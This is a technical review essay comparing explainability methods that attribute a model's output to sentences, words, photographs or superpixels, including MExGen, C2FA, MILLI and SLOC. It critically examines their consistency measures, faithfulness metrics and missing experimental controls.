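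Another early study, *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* by Rychener and colleagues, presents a method called GUTEK that scores only sentences. Yoshikawa and colleagues incorrectly describe the study as improving word scores by masking sentences. GUTEK removes as few sentences at a time as possible and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs. Rychener and colleagues tested it on classifiers that judge whether a passage answers a question, where the sentence containing the answer should score highest. The passages averaged about five sentences and 138 words.

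With ten queries, GUTEK's overlap with the correct sentence was 89% for one classifier and 91% for another. Summing LIME's word scores by sentence gave an overlap of 38% for both classifiers with ten queries, and 58% and 70% with 100. This is strong evidence for estimating sentence scores directly when few queries are available, but the test did not evaluate scores for individual words.

Rychener and colleagues also found that deleting a sentence changed BERT's representation of a text less than deleting the same number of random words. The distance between the distributions of altered and original texts was 4.1 for sentences and 8.6 for words. They point out that refining an explanation from sentences to words would reduce the number of possible masks but still give the model unnatural texts. The distances don't show how often unnatural texts cause wrong predictions.

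*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) takes units of intermediate size from a constituency parse, a tree that groups words into phrases and phrases into sentences. It runs Kernel SHAP separately at each level of the tree, with the groups at that level as features, so a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores.

Mosca and colleagues compared GrammarSHAP with adding up Kernel SHAP word scores along the same tree. On 20 texts, GrammarSHAP took an average of 183 seconds, adding up word scores took 3,554 and SHAP's Partition explainer took 2. They report that only GrammarSHAP found phrases whose sentiment opposed the prediction. But GrammarSHAP also replaces hidden words with mask tokens instead of words from other texts, a change made partly to help find such phrases, so its choice of units may not explain the result. Their evaluation consists of running times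 and a few examples. *SyntaxShap* (2024) later applied syntax to explanations of generated text.

### MExGen

The methods above explain classifiers, which return a number for each class, but a language model that summarises a document or answers a question returns text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces MExGen, which first converts that text into a number with a function called a scalarizer.

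If the model's token probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original output:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Here $x$ is the masked document, $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original output, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before $y_t$. The model does not generate any new text. For example, if the average is −0.1 with the full document and −2.3 without one sentence, that sentence's leave-one-out score is the difference, 2.2. The calculation can require probabilities for very unlikely tokens, so a service that returns only the top few tokens' probabilities may not be enough.

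If the service returns only text, MExGen generates a new output for each masked document and measures its similarity to the original output. One measure compares embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. Another, BERTScore, matches the two texts token by token, and others use a separate summarisation or inference model. With these measures, a sentence scores zero if removing it makes the model less confident but leaves its output unchanged.

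MExGen then proceeds from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the document into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words, using a parser. Phrases have at most ten words.
2. Score the units at a coarse level, usually sentences.
3. Select a few sentences, either automatically or by asking the user.
4. Replace each selected sentence with its phrases or words, and keep the others whole.
5. Score this mixed list of units.

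In the summarisation experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues scaled the sentence scores to lie between −1 and 1. They then split at most three sentences whose absolute score exceeded a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. For question answering, they split only the top sentence.

To score the units, MExGen can remove each one alone or use one of two methods whose number of queries grows in proportion to the number of units. L-SHAP is a local version of the Shapley value that hides a unit together with at most two others, all within two places of it. It takes about nine queries per unit if the outputs are stored and reused. C-LIME fits a linear regression using ten queries per unit and hides at most three units at a time, whereas ordinary LIME may hide nearly all of them.

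Nothing makes the fine scores agree with the coarse ones. The second round estimates every score again, including those of the sentences that remain whole. In the three-word text with output $z_1z_2z_3$, removing either sentence lowers the output by 1, so both score 1. If we split sentence A, each of its two words also scores 1, so the words sum to 2 although the sentence scored 1. With C-LIME, the second round never hides more than three words of a 20-word sentence at once, so no query in that round measures the effect of the whole sentence.

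Adding the sentence queries from the first round to the regression in the second, as in the single-regression form of C2FA, would connect the levels. The sum of a sentence's word scores would then have to fit the effect of removing that sentence, without any additional queries.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on 100 articles from each of two summarisation datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on 200 questions from SQuAD. They removed up to 20% of each text's tokens, starting with the highest-ranked units, and measured the change in the output. The baseline was the Partition explainer with about as many queries as the costlier of L-SHAP and C-LIME. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better:

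| Dataset and model | Partition explainer | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME and L-SHAP beat the Partition explainer in every row, though often narrowly. The paper's claim that C-LIME consistently outperforms all the other methods does not hold for DistilBart on CNN/Daily Mail. These results don't isolate the benefit of refinement, because the Partition explainer differs from MExGen in its units and scoring method. A comparison with C-LIME applied to all phrases at once would show how much refinement saves and what it misses.

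They also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, using ten XSUM articles. Participants judged explanations based on BERTScore more faithful than those based on log probabilities, although log probabilities had done better in the automated tests. Fifty-six percent preferred multi-level explanations and 44% preferred sentence-level ones, which is not a significant difference. Because the survey didn't show that users prefer refinement, the case for it rests on the computation it saves and the detail it provides.

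### Passages in a language model's context

A language model often answers a question using documents supplied with the question, called the context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines context attribution as scoring each unit of the context by its contribution to the response. According to Sarpong and Commey, a unit can be anything from part of a token to a whole document, and hierarchical methods require the user to choose the levels in advance. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) uses sentences, citing a user study in which paragraphs and documents were not the best units for people checking facts by hand.

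Many methods score text at only one level. As *SelfCite* (2025) describes it, ContextCite removes random sets of context sentences, records the probability of the original response, and fits a linear surrogate with Lasso. This is essentially LIME with sentences as features. *TracLLM* (2025) traces an output to sentences, paragraphs or fixed-length passages in a long context. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains a separate model on many prompts and responses to judge how well their sentences fit together, then uses it to find the prompt sentences that most influenced a given response sentence. According to the paper, these scores are observational and do not establish causes.

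Other methods treat whole documents as players and compute their Shapley values. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes them for every token of the answer, which is feasible only for a small number of documents. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes an approximation called Cluster Shapley to reduce the computation needed to value the documents behind a summary.

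*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids this computation by dividing the answer instead of the sources. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum, over the points, of the best rating in the set. Suppose an answer makes two points that count for 1 each, and sources 1 and 2 both fully support the first, but only source 1 supports the second. The sources split the credit for the first point equally, so source 1 gets 1.5 in total and source 2 gets 0.5. Each source's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the points, but scores don't add up across levels of the context, such as documents and their paragraphs. The ratings also measure only support for the answer, and a source can support an answer that the model would have given without it.

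Some methods accept units of any size but score each size separately. AT2, the method presented in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), can score sentences, words or tokens of the context, or sentences of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares sentence and word units in 20 conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sentences worked better for AT2 and for average attention weights. The paper attributes this to models giving high attention to punctuation and other minor tokens, an effect that is smoothed out by averaging over a sentence. Words worked better for a third method, AttnTrace, but required so many more runs of the model that the researchers used sentences throughout.

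*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) works bottom-up, but averages token scores instead of adding them. Averaging makes sentences of different lengths comparable, but it breaks the consistency property and can hide a single decisive word. For example, a 20-word sentence with one word at 0.5 and the rest at zero scores 0.025, less than a two-word sentence with 0.1 for each word. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) evaluates token scores at document level by checking whether tokens from the document that contains the answer rank higher.

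MExGen's top-down route is also still in use. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it with L-SHAP to three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, splitting only the top-ranked sentence into words. C2FA estimates sentence and word scores jointly, but none of the context methods above does this for two levels of the context.

### What refinement can miss

Top-down refinement never scores the words in a sentence whose own score is near zero. Suppose a review contains "The brilliant cast is wasted on a dull script", and an additive sentiment model gives 0.4 to "brilliant", −0.2 each to "wasted" and "dull", and 0 to the other words, so the sentence scores zero. If five other sentences score 0.1 each, refinement splits those into words and misses "brilliant", even if it is the most influential word in the review. Ranking sentences by absolute score, as MExGen does, doesn't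 help, because the total is still zero.

In an additive model without negative word scores, a low-scoring sentence cannot contain a high-scoring word, because each sentence scores at least as much as any of its words. If we score words only in the top five sentences and the sixth sentence scores 0.03, no word that we skipped can score more than 0.03.

Repetition causes a different failure, which can occur even if nothing counts against the prediction. Like two cat photographs in one bag, two sentences that state the same fact can both score zero when removed one at a time. L-SHAP with MExGen's settings never hides two sentences together if they are five or more places apart, so it misses a fact repeated at that distance. C-LIME can hide any two sentences together, but it rarely hides a particular pair. With 100 sentences and 1,000 masks, split equally between those that hide one, two and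 three sentences, the chance that at least one mask hides both is only about one in four. Repetition is common in retrieved documents, which often overlap because they answer the same query.

h-Shap's pruning of images can also lose an object that a grid line cuts in two. MExGen avoids this error by leaving the rest of the document in place while it scores the words of a selected sentence.

Joint estimation does not exclude any words in advance, but it needs enough word queries to find "brilliant", since the sentence queries show only a total of zero. A safeguard that needs fewer queries is to split each of the 95 unselected sentences in half and remove each half separately. This adds 190 queries, bringing the total to 390, less than a fifth of the number needed to score every word. In the example, the first half, "The brilliant cast is", would score 0.4 and the second −0.4, so the sentence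 would qualify for refinement. The check fails only if the opposing words fall in the same half and cancel out, or if another sentence repeats the same information.

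## How is agreement between levels tested, and what have the tests found?

A method that scores both the wholes and the parts of an input needs one test that compares the two sets of scores with each other and another that compares them with the model's behaviour or with known labels. The second test is needed because scores that agree can still be wrong, since one can split any sentence score into word scores that add up to it. Yoshikawa and colleagues use both kinds of test in their two experiments with C2FA, which fits the two sets of scores jointly.

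### Measures of agreement

The first measure is the squared distance between the HiFAs and the summed LoFAs,

$$\|\alpha - M\beta\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\Bigl(\alpha_j - \sum_{d=1}^{D_j}\beta_{jd}\Bigr)^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the consistency property holds. In the three-word text, separate fits gave each sentence 1/3, while the word scores summed to 1/4 and 1/8. The squared distance is therefore $(1/12)^2 + (5/24)^2 \approx 0.050$.

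This number depends on the size of the scores as well as on how badly they match. Halving every score divides it by four, and a penalty strong enough to push all the scores to zero reduces it to zero too. Dividing by $\|\alpha\|^2$ removes the dependence on size and gives 0.23 in the example, but Yoshikawa and colleagues report the undivided distance.

The second measure is the share of inputs in which the part with the highest LoFA lies in the whole with the highest HiFA. The share expected by chance depends on the number of wholes. If the scores at both levels are random, the top superpixel in a bag of four photographs lies in the top photograph 25% of the time.

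Bottom-up estimation can exceed that level of agreement even when the scores contain no information about the model. Suppose a review has four sentences of 15 words each, and every word score is independent random noise. If each sentence's score is the sum of its word scores, the highest-scoring word lies in the highest-scoring sentence about 44% of the time, because it raises its own sentence's total.

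A method can get a perfect result on both measures without querying the model about any part. It can assign each photograph's entire score to one of its superpixels, chosen at random, and zero to the rest. The sums then match exactly, and the top superpixel lies in the top photograph as long as some photograph has a positive score. The second measure can also count correct scores as a failure, as in the earlier review whose top sentence had ten mild words.

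### Measures of correctness and faithfulness

If we know which photographs show a cat, we can check how highly a method ranks them. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives a relevant item at rank $i$ a credit of $1/\log_2(i+1)$, adds up the credits and divides by the highest possible total. For a bag of four photographs with one cat, the score is 1 if the cat photograph comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.50 if third and 0.43 if last. A random ranking scores 0.64 on average.

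For superpixels, Yoshikawa and colleagues treat the LoFAs as predictions of which pixels show a cat, and compute the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a random cat pixel scores higher than a random non-cat pixel, with ties counting half.

The result depends heavily on which pixels are compared. For example, a bag might contain four photographs of equal size, with a cat filling 30% of one of them. A map that gives every superpixel in that photograph the same positive score, and all others zero, has an AUROC of 0.5 within the photograph, the same as guessing. Over the whole bag, its AUROC is 0.91, because most of the pixels outside the cat are in the other three photographs, where every score is zero. Yoshikawa and colleagues do not specify whether they compute AUROC within each photograph or over the whole bag.

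NDCG and AUROC compare scores with labels, so they measure faithfulness only if the model relies on the labelled objects. Insertion and deletion scores use the model itself. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's output as features are removed in order of their attribution, highest first. A lower area is better because it means the output fell quickly. The insertion score is the area under the curve as features are added to an empty input in the same order, and a higher area is better.

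Suppose a model outputs 1 if any of four photographs shows a cat and 0 otherwise, and only one does. If we join the five outputs with straight lines, the deletion score is 0.125 when we remove that photograph first, 0.375 when we remove it second, and 0.875 when we remove it last. Even a perfect ranking therefore has a deletion score above zero, and the best possible score depends on the number of photographs in the bag.

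Both scores use only the order of the features, so neither can be used to check whether a sentence's score has the right size. If the model needs all three words of a text, deleting any one of them drops the output to zero, so every ranking gets the same deletion score.

*Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) defines the completeness gap of a mask as the change in output from a baseline to the masked input, minus the sum of the scores of the visible features. In the three-word text, C2FA's scores with every mask counted once are 2/7 for sentence A and 4/21 for sentence B. With the full text visible, the gap is $1 - 10/21 = 11/21$. With only one sentence visible, the output is 0, so the gap is −2/7 for A and −4/21 for B. The scores agree exactly across levels but are wrong about the effect of each sentence alone and of the two together.

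Different measures can also rank the same methods differently. Haddad and colleagues tested their own method, SLOC, which fits a score for each pixel to the model's outputs on masked images. The table compares SLOC with the best other method in each test. The first two rows give the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points.

| Test | Model | SLOC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
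| Insertion minus deletion, ImageNet | DenseNet201 | 51.4 | 46.7 |
| Insertion minus deletion, ImageNet | ViT-Small | 54.0 | 42.0 |
| FunnyBirds, overall score | ResNet-50 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| FunnyBirds, overall score | ViT-Base | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Overlap with object outlines (mean IoU) | ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

SLOC clearly leads on insertion and deletion but trails on outlines. Haddad and colleagues note that better segmentation need not mean a better explanation. The same objection applies to ShapBPT's overlap scores and to the AUROC in the C2FA experiment.

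One weakness of insertion and deletion is that they feed the model unfamiliar inputs. FunnyBirds reduces this problem by including images with altered bird parts in training, so the model has seen such changes before the test. A method can also raise its insertion and deletion scores by selecting maps that score well on them. A variant of SLOC monitors insertion minus deletion on each image while fitting and keeps the best map, which raised SLOC's result on DenseNet201 from 51.4 to 56.4.

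### MILLI and the other comparison methods

Yoshikawa and colleagues compared C2FA with five methods, which combine a few ways of scoring wholes and parts. $N_H$ is the number of queries that mask wholes, and $N_L$ is the number that mask parts.

| Method | Scores of wholes | Scores of parts | Sums match | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | LIME | LIME | No | $N_H + N_L$ |
| MILLI | MILLI | LIME | No | $N_H + N_L$ |
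| Bottom-up LIME | Sums of part scores | LIME | Yes | $N_L$ |
| Top-down LIME | LIME | Random | Yes | $N_H$ |
| Top-down MILLI | MILLI | Random | Yes | $N_H$ |
| C2FA | Joint fit | Joint fit | Yes | $N_H + N_L$ |

Three of the five methods get their part scores from the same LIME procedure, and the other two draw them at random. LIME is therefore the only serious baseline for C2FA at the lower level.

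MILLI, the method of Early and colleagues for bags of instances, scores only wholes. An instance's rank $r$ when tested alone, which starts at 0 for the top instance, determines how often it appears in the masks. For a bag of $k$ instances, one of the two forms of the formula is

$$p(r) = (2a-1)\Bigl(1-\frac{r}{k}\Bigr)e^{-br} + 1 - a,$$

where the settings $a$ and $b$ control how strongly the masks favour certain ranks. With $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.5$ and four instances, the probabilities of keeping them are 0.80, 0.47, 0.31 and 0.23, from first to last. The weight of a mask in the regression is the average of $p(r)$ over the instances it keeps. A mask that keeps the first and last instances has a weight of 0.52, while one that keeps the last two has a weight of 0.27. LIME and Kernel SHAP would give these two masks equal weight.

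Early and colleagues compared MILLI with other methods on three datasets with labelled instances. Its average ranking score was 0.85, against 0.81 for the next-best methods, on a version of NDCG that emphasises the top of the ranking. MILLI did best on bags of handwritten digits, with 0.942. In these bags, an 8 alone made one class, a 9 alone made another, and both together made a third, so the meaning of each digit depended on the others. But when Early and colleagues measured how removing instances changed the output, MILLI had no clear lead on these bags. They attribute this to the measures, since MILLI ordered the most important digits better than other methods did and the rest about as well.

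On colon tissue, where one epithelial nucleus is enough to make a bag positive, MILLI scored 0.786. A much simpler method scored 0.827. It averages the model's output for an instance alone with the drop in output when that instance is removed from the bag. The task with cat photographs follows the same rule, so this method would have been a natural baseline. It needs 11 queries for a bag of five photographs.

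MILLI's initial ranking also takes one query per instance. Yoshikawa and colleagues do not say whether $N_H$ includes those queries. If it doesn't, MILLI had up to twice as many queries as LIME on the photographs when $N_H$ was 5.

The design of the top-down baselines makes them weak. They draw the part scores in whole $j$ from a normal distribution with mean $\alpha_j$ and standard deviation $1/D_j$, then adjust one part's score to make the totals match. Suppose a photograph has a score of 0.9 and 20 superpixels. Nineteen superpixels score about 0.9 each, or 17.1 in total, so the last must score about −16.2. If another photograph with 20 superpixels scores −0.05, its adjusted superpixel gets about +0.9 and could rank first in the whole bag. Drawing around $\alpha_j/D_j$, or dividing the score equally, would avoid these absurd values without any additional queries.

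### Bags of photographs

The first experiment used the bags of three to five photographs in which a single cat photograph makes the bag positive. Yoshikawa and colleagues took the photographs from Pascal VOC, which includes outlines of the objects. They used 5,000 bags for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing, half of them positive.

The model is a DeepSets network. It adds up ResNet-50's representations of the photographs, so their order does not affect its output. The model classified 94.5% of the test bags correctly. Yoshikawa and colleagues scored explanations only for positive bags, about 1,000 in all, because a bag without cats has no correct ranking. The results therefore do not show how the methods explain a false alarm.

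With only five photograph queries, C2FA had the best NDCG, insertion and deletion scores for photographs at every number of superpixel queries ($N_L$) tested. Its lead was largest when $N_L$ was small. Bottom-up LIME improved with more superpixel queries but still scored worse than C2FA. The other methods use no superpixel queries, so their photograph scores stayed the same.

With 20 photograph queries, all the methods except bottom-up LIME had equally good NDCG and insertion scores, so C2FA's lead with five photograph queries matters less in practice. At $N_L = 50$, C2FA had used 55 queries, whereas LIME's photograph scores used only five. A bag of five photographs has 32 possible masks, so 55 queries are enough to test every mask and leave 23 for superpixels.

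The results for superpixels are more impressive. With 20 photograph queries, C2FA's AUROC at $N_L = 50$ was comparable to that of the next-best methods at $N_L = 150$. Its deletion score at 50 was about as good as theirs at 100. The next-best methods in AUROC were LIME, MILLI and bottom-up LIME, which share one way of scoring superpixels. Bottom-up LIME needs no photograph queries, so the saving depends on which method one compares:

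| Result that C2FA matches | C2FA | LIME at both levels | Bottom-up LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 20 + 50 = 70 | 20 + 150 = 170 | 150 |
| Deletion score | 20 + 50 = 70 | 20 + 100 = 120 | 100 |

Even compared with bottom-up LIME, C2FA needed about half as many queries for AUROC and nearly a third fewer for deletion. This is the strongest evidence for joint estimation in either experiment. It also fits the theory, in which photograph queries help the superpixel scores most when superpixel queries are scarce.

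Whether those scores locate the cat or only the right photograph depends on how Yoshikawa and colleagues computed AUROC. If they compared pixels across the whole bag, dividing each photograph's score equally among its pixels could have beaten C2FA. The flat map's 0.91 suggests this, since the labelled axis for this measure runs from 0.60 to 0.75. Top-down LIME, as described, should also have done well in that comparison, because nearly all its superpixel scores are close to the score of their photograph. It ranked below ordinary LIME, so they probably compared pixels within photographs, unless they ran top-down LIME differently from their description.

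The squared distance between the levels was nearly zero for C2FA and clearly larger for LIME and MILLI. This is expected for C2FA, because its algorithm stops only once the constraint violation is very small. The agreement between the top superpixel and the top photograph is more informative. C2FA scored highest on this measure at every $N_L$, with its clearest lead at values up to 150. The plot's axis is labelled from 0.4 to 0.8, while chance would give about 0.26 if bags of three, four and five photographs were equally common.

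In their three example bags, LIME gave the cat photographs HiFAs of 0.91, 0.96 and 0.94, and C2FA gave them 0.89, 0.94 and 0.92. Joint estimation under the constraint barely changed the photograph scores, which were already good, and mainly moved the superpixel scores towards the right photograph.

### Product reviews

The second experiment used 500 Amazon reviews for validation and 1,000 for testing. The model was a version of BERT trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, with an accuracy of 94.7%. The reviews have no labels for individual sentences or words, so Yoshikawa and colleagues could test only faithfulness and agreement.

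C2FA had the best deletion and insertion scores for words at every number of word queries. For sentences, with five sentence queries, its deletion score was no better than those of MILLI and top-down MILLI up to 150 word queries, and sometimes worse, but it was the best from 200 onwards. The axis labels for these sentence scores run only from 0.53 to 0.55, so the methods differ by only hundredths.

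With 50 sentence queries, the two MILLI methods did better than C2FA at every $N_L$, and more word queries did not change the sentence scores. In these results, MILLI is the better choice for someone who wants good sentence scores and can run 50 sentence queries. MILLI may do better partly because it tests each sentence alone before it chooses its masks. The surrogate of Early and colleagues also has a constant term, which C2FA's lacks. This could help because BERT still returns a probability when every word is hidden.

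Even with C2FA, the top word was in the top sentence in fewer than half of the reviews, and the plot's axis labels run from 0.25 to 0.45. C2FA's share stayed fairly high at every $N_L$, but bottom-up LIME did slightly better up to 100 word queries. LIME's word scores are noisiest with so few queries, so its lead may come from the top word raising its own sentence's total. In the invented four-sentence reviews, noise alone produced 44% agreement, near the top of the plotted range. These figures are therefore weak evidence that any of the methods found the decisive words.

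C2FA's squared distance was again nearly zero, but here its scores were also very small. In the paper's example of a two-sentence review, the axis for C2FA's sentence scores ends at 0.04, and the axis for bottom-up LIME's ends at 0.50. If C2FA's two scores are at most 0.04, the squared distance would be at most $2 \times 0.04^2 = 0.0032$ even if the word scores in each sentence summed to zero, and that would look like zero on a plot with an axis up to 0.6. The photograph scores are around 0.9, which is large enough to avoid this problem.

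The same review shows the gains and limits of joint estimation. It begins "do not buy this product", and in the second sentence the reviewer complains that the item breaks easily and is "labeled poorly". With 50 queries at each level, bottom-up LIME's five highest-scoring words all came from the second sentence, while C2FA's top five included "not", "this" and "buy" from the first. Yoshikawa and colleagues attribute this to C2FA's use of the first sentence's high HiFA. But "poorly" still ranks first for C2FA, so if the first sentence has the higher score, the word and sentence scores disagree for this review.

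A longer example, about a detective novel, ends with "i recommend it". C2FA's sentence queries picked this sentence as the most important, which seems sensible, but within it "it", "i" and the full stop all scored higher than "recommend". The 50 queries on words were too few to divide the sentence's score sensibly. LIME did worse, ranking "says" and a full stop from two other sentences highest.

### Equal budgets and missing controls

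Plotting results against $N_L$ leaves out the queries that C2FA uses on wholes. A fair comparison with bottom-up LIME would give both methods the same total number of queries. In the review experiment, C2FA uses 50 sentence queries, so its result at 50 word queries should be compared with bottom-up LIME's result at 100. It is hard to tell from the plots how much of C2FA's lead would remain.

The most important missing control is an ordinary LIME regression on the parts, with the whole-group masks added as rows. It would use the same queries as C2FA and differ only in the penalty on the sums, as the single-regression form of the method showed. If it did equally well, C2FA's performance would come from the mixture of masks, not from the separate sentence surrogate or the alternating algorithm. Bottom-up LIME can't serve as this control because it uses no whole-group masks.

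A second control would estimate the scores of the wholes and divide each equally among its parts. A method's lead over this baseline would show how much it has learned about the parts. For the photographs, a third control would run the model on each photograph alone, which takes at most five queries. This baseline might do less well than the one-is-enough rule suggests. With 20 photograph queries, NDCG was highest for nearly all methods, but the labelled axis for insertion ends at 0.70, well below the 0.875 expected in a four-photograph bag with one cat. The network was trained only on bags of three to five photographs, so it may be less confident about smaller bags.

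Other choices make the size of C2FA's advantage uncertain. Yoshikawa and colleagues describe how they tuned C2FA's penalties on validation data but not whether they tuned the baselines the same way. The validation bags contain photographs from the training part of Pascal VOC, so the researchers may have tuned the penalties on images the model had learned from. They ran each evaluation three times with different random seeds and report standard deviations, but they used one model per task and report no significance tests.

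SLOC is a close relative of the missing regression. Haddad and colleagues find pixel scores $a$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{1}{|m|}\bigl(r(x^m) - a \cdot m\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of random masks, $|m|$ is the number of visible pixels and $r(x^m)$ is the output for the masked image minus the output for a black one. They add penalties that favour smooth maps with few large scores. Apart from these penalties, this is a LIME-style regression in which the output for the black image serves as a fixed constant. It treats the model as a black box and needs no separate scores for regions.

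Their owl example shows how large masks can find a small object. The model's response is 0.8 for the full photograph and stays there when different rectangles near the edges are hidden. If no score is negative, all of the 0.8 must lie in the central strip that remains visible every time. This works because the visible areas overlap in a region smaller than any of them. The wholes of a nested input do not overlap, so no combination of masks that hide whole photographs can isolate anything smaller than one photograph.

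Haddad and colleagues draw their masks patch by patch, so their results do not show the effect of adding masks for whole regions. FunnyBirds would suit a test of this because the effect of each bird part is known. One could sum the pixel scores within a wing or beak and compare the total with the effect of removing that part. Neither C2FA experiment makes this comparison.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication, test or application of C2FA, although a minor one could easily go unnoticed. The published evidence for it comes from one image model and one BERT classifier, both small by current standards.
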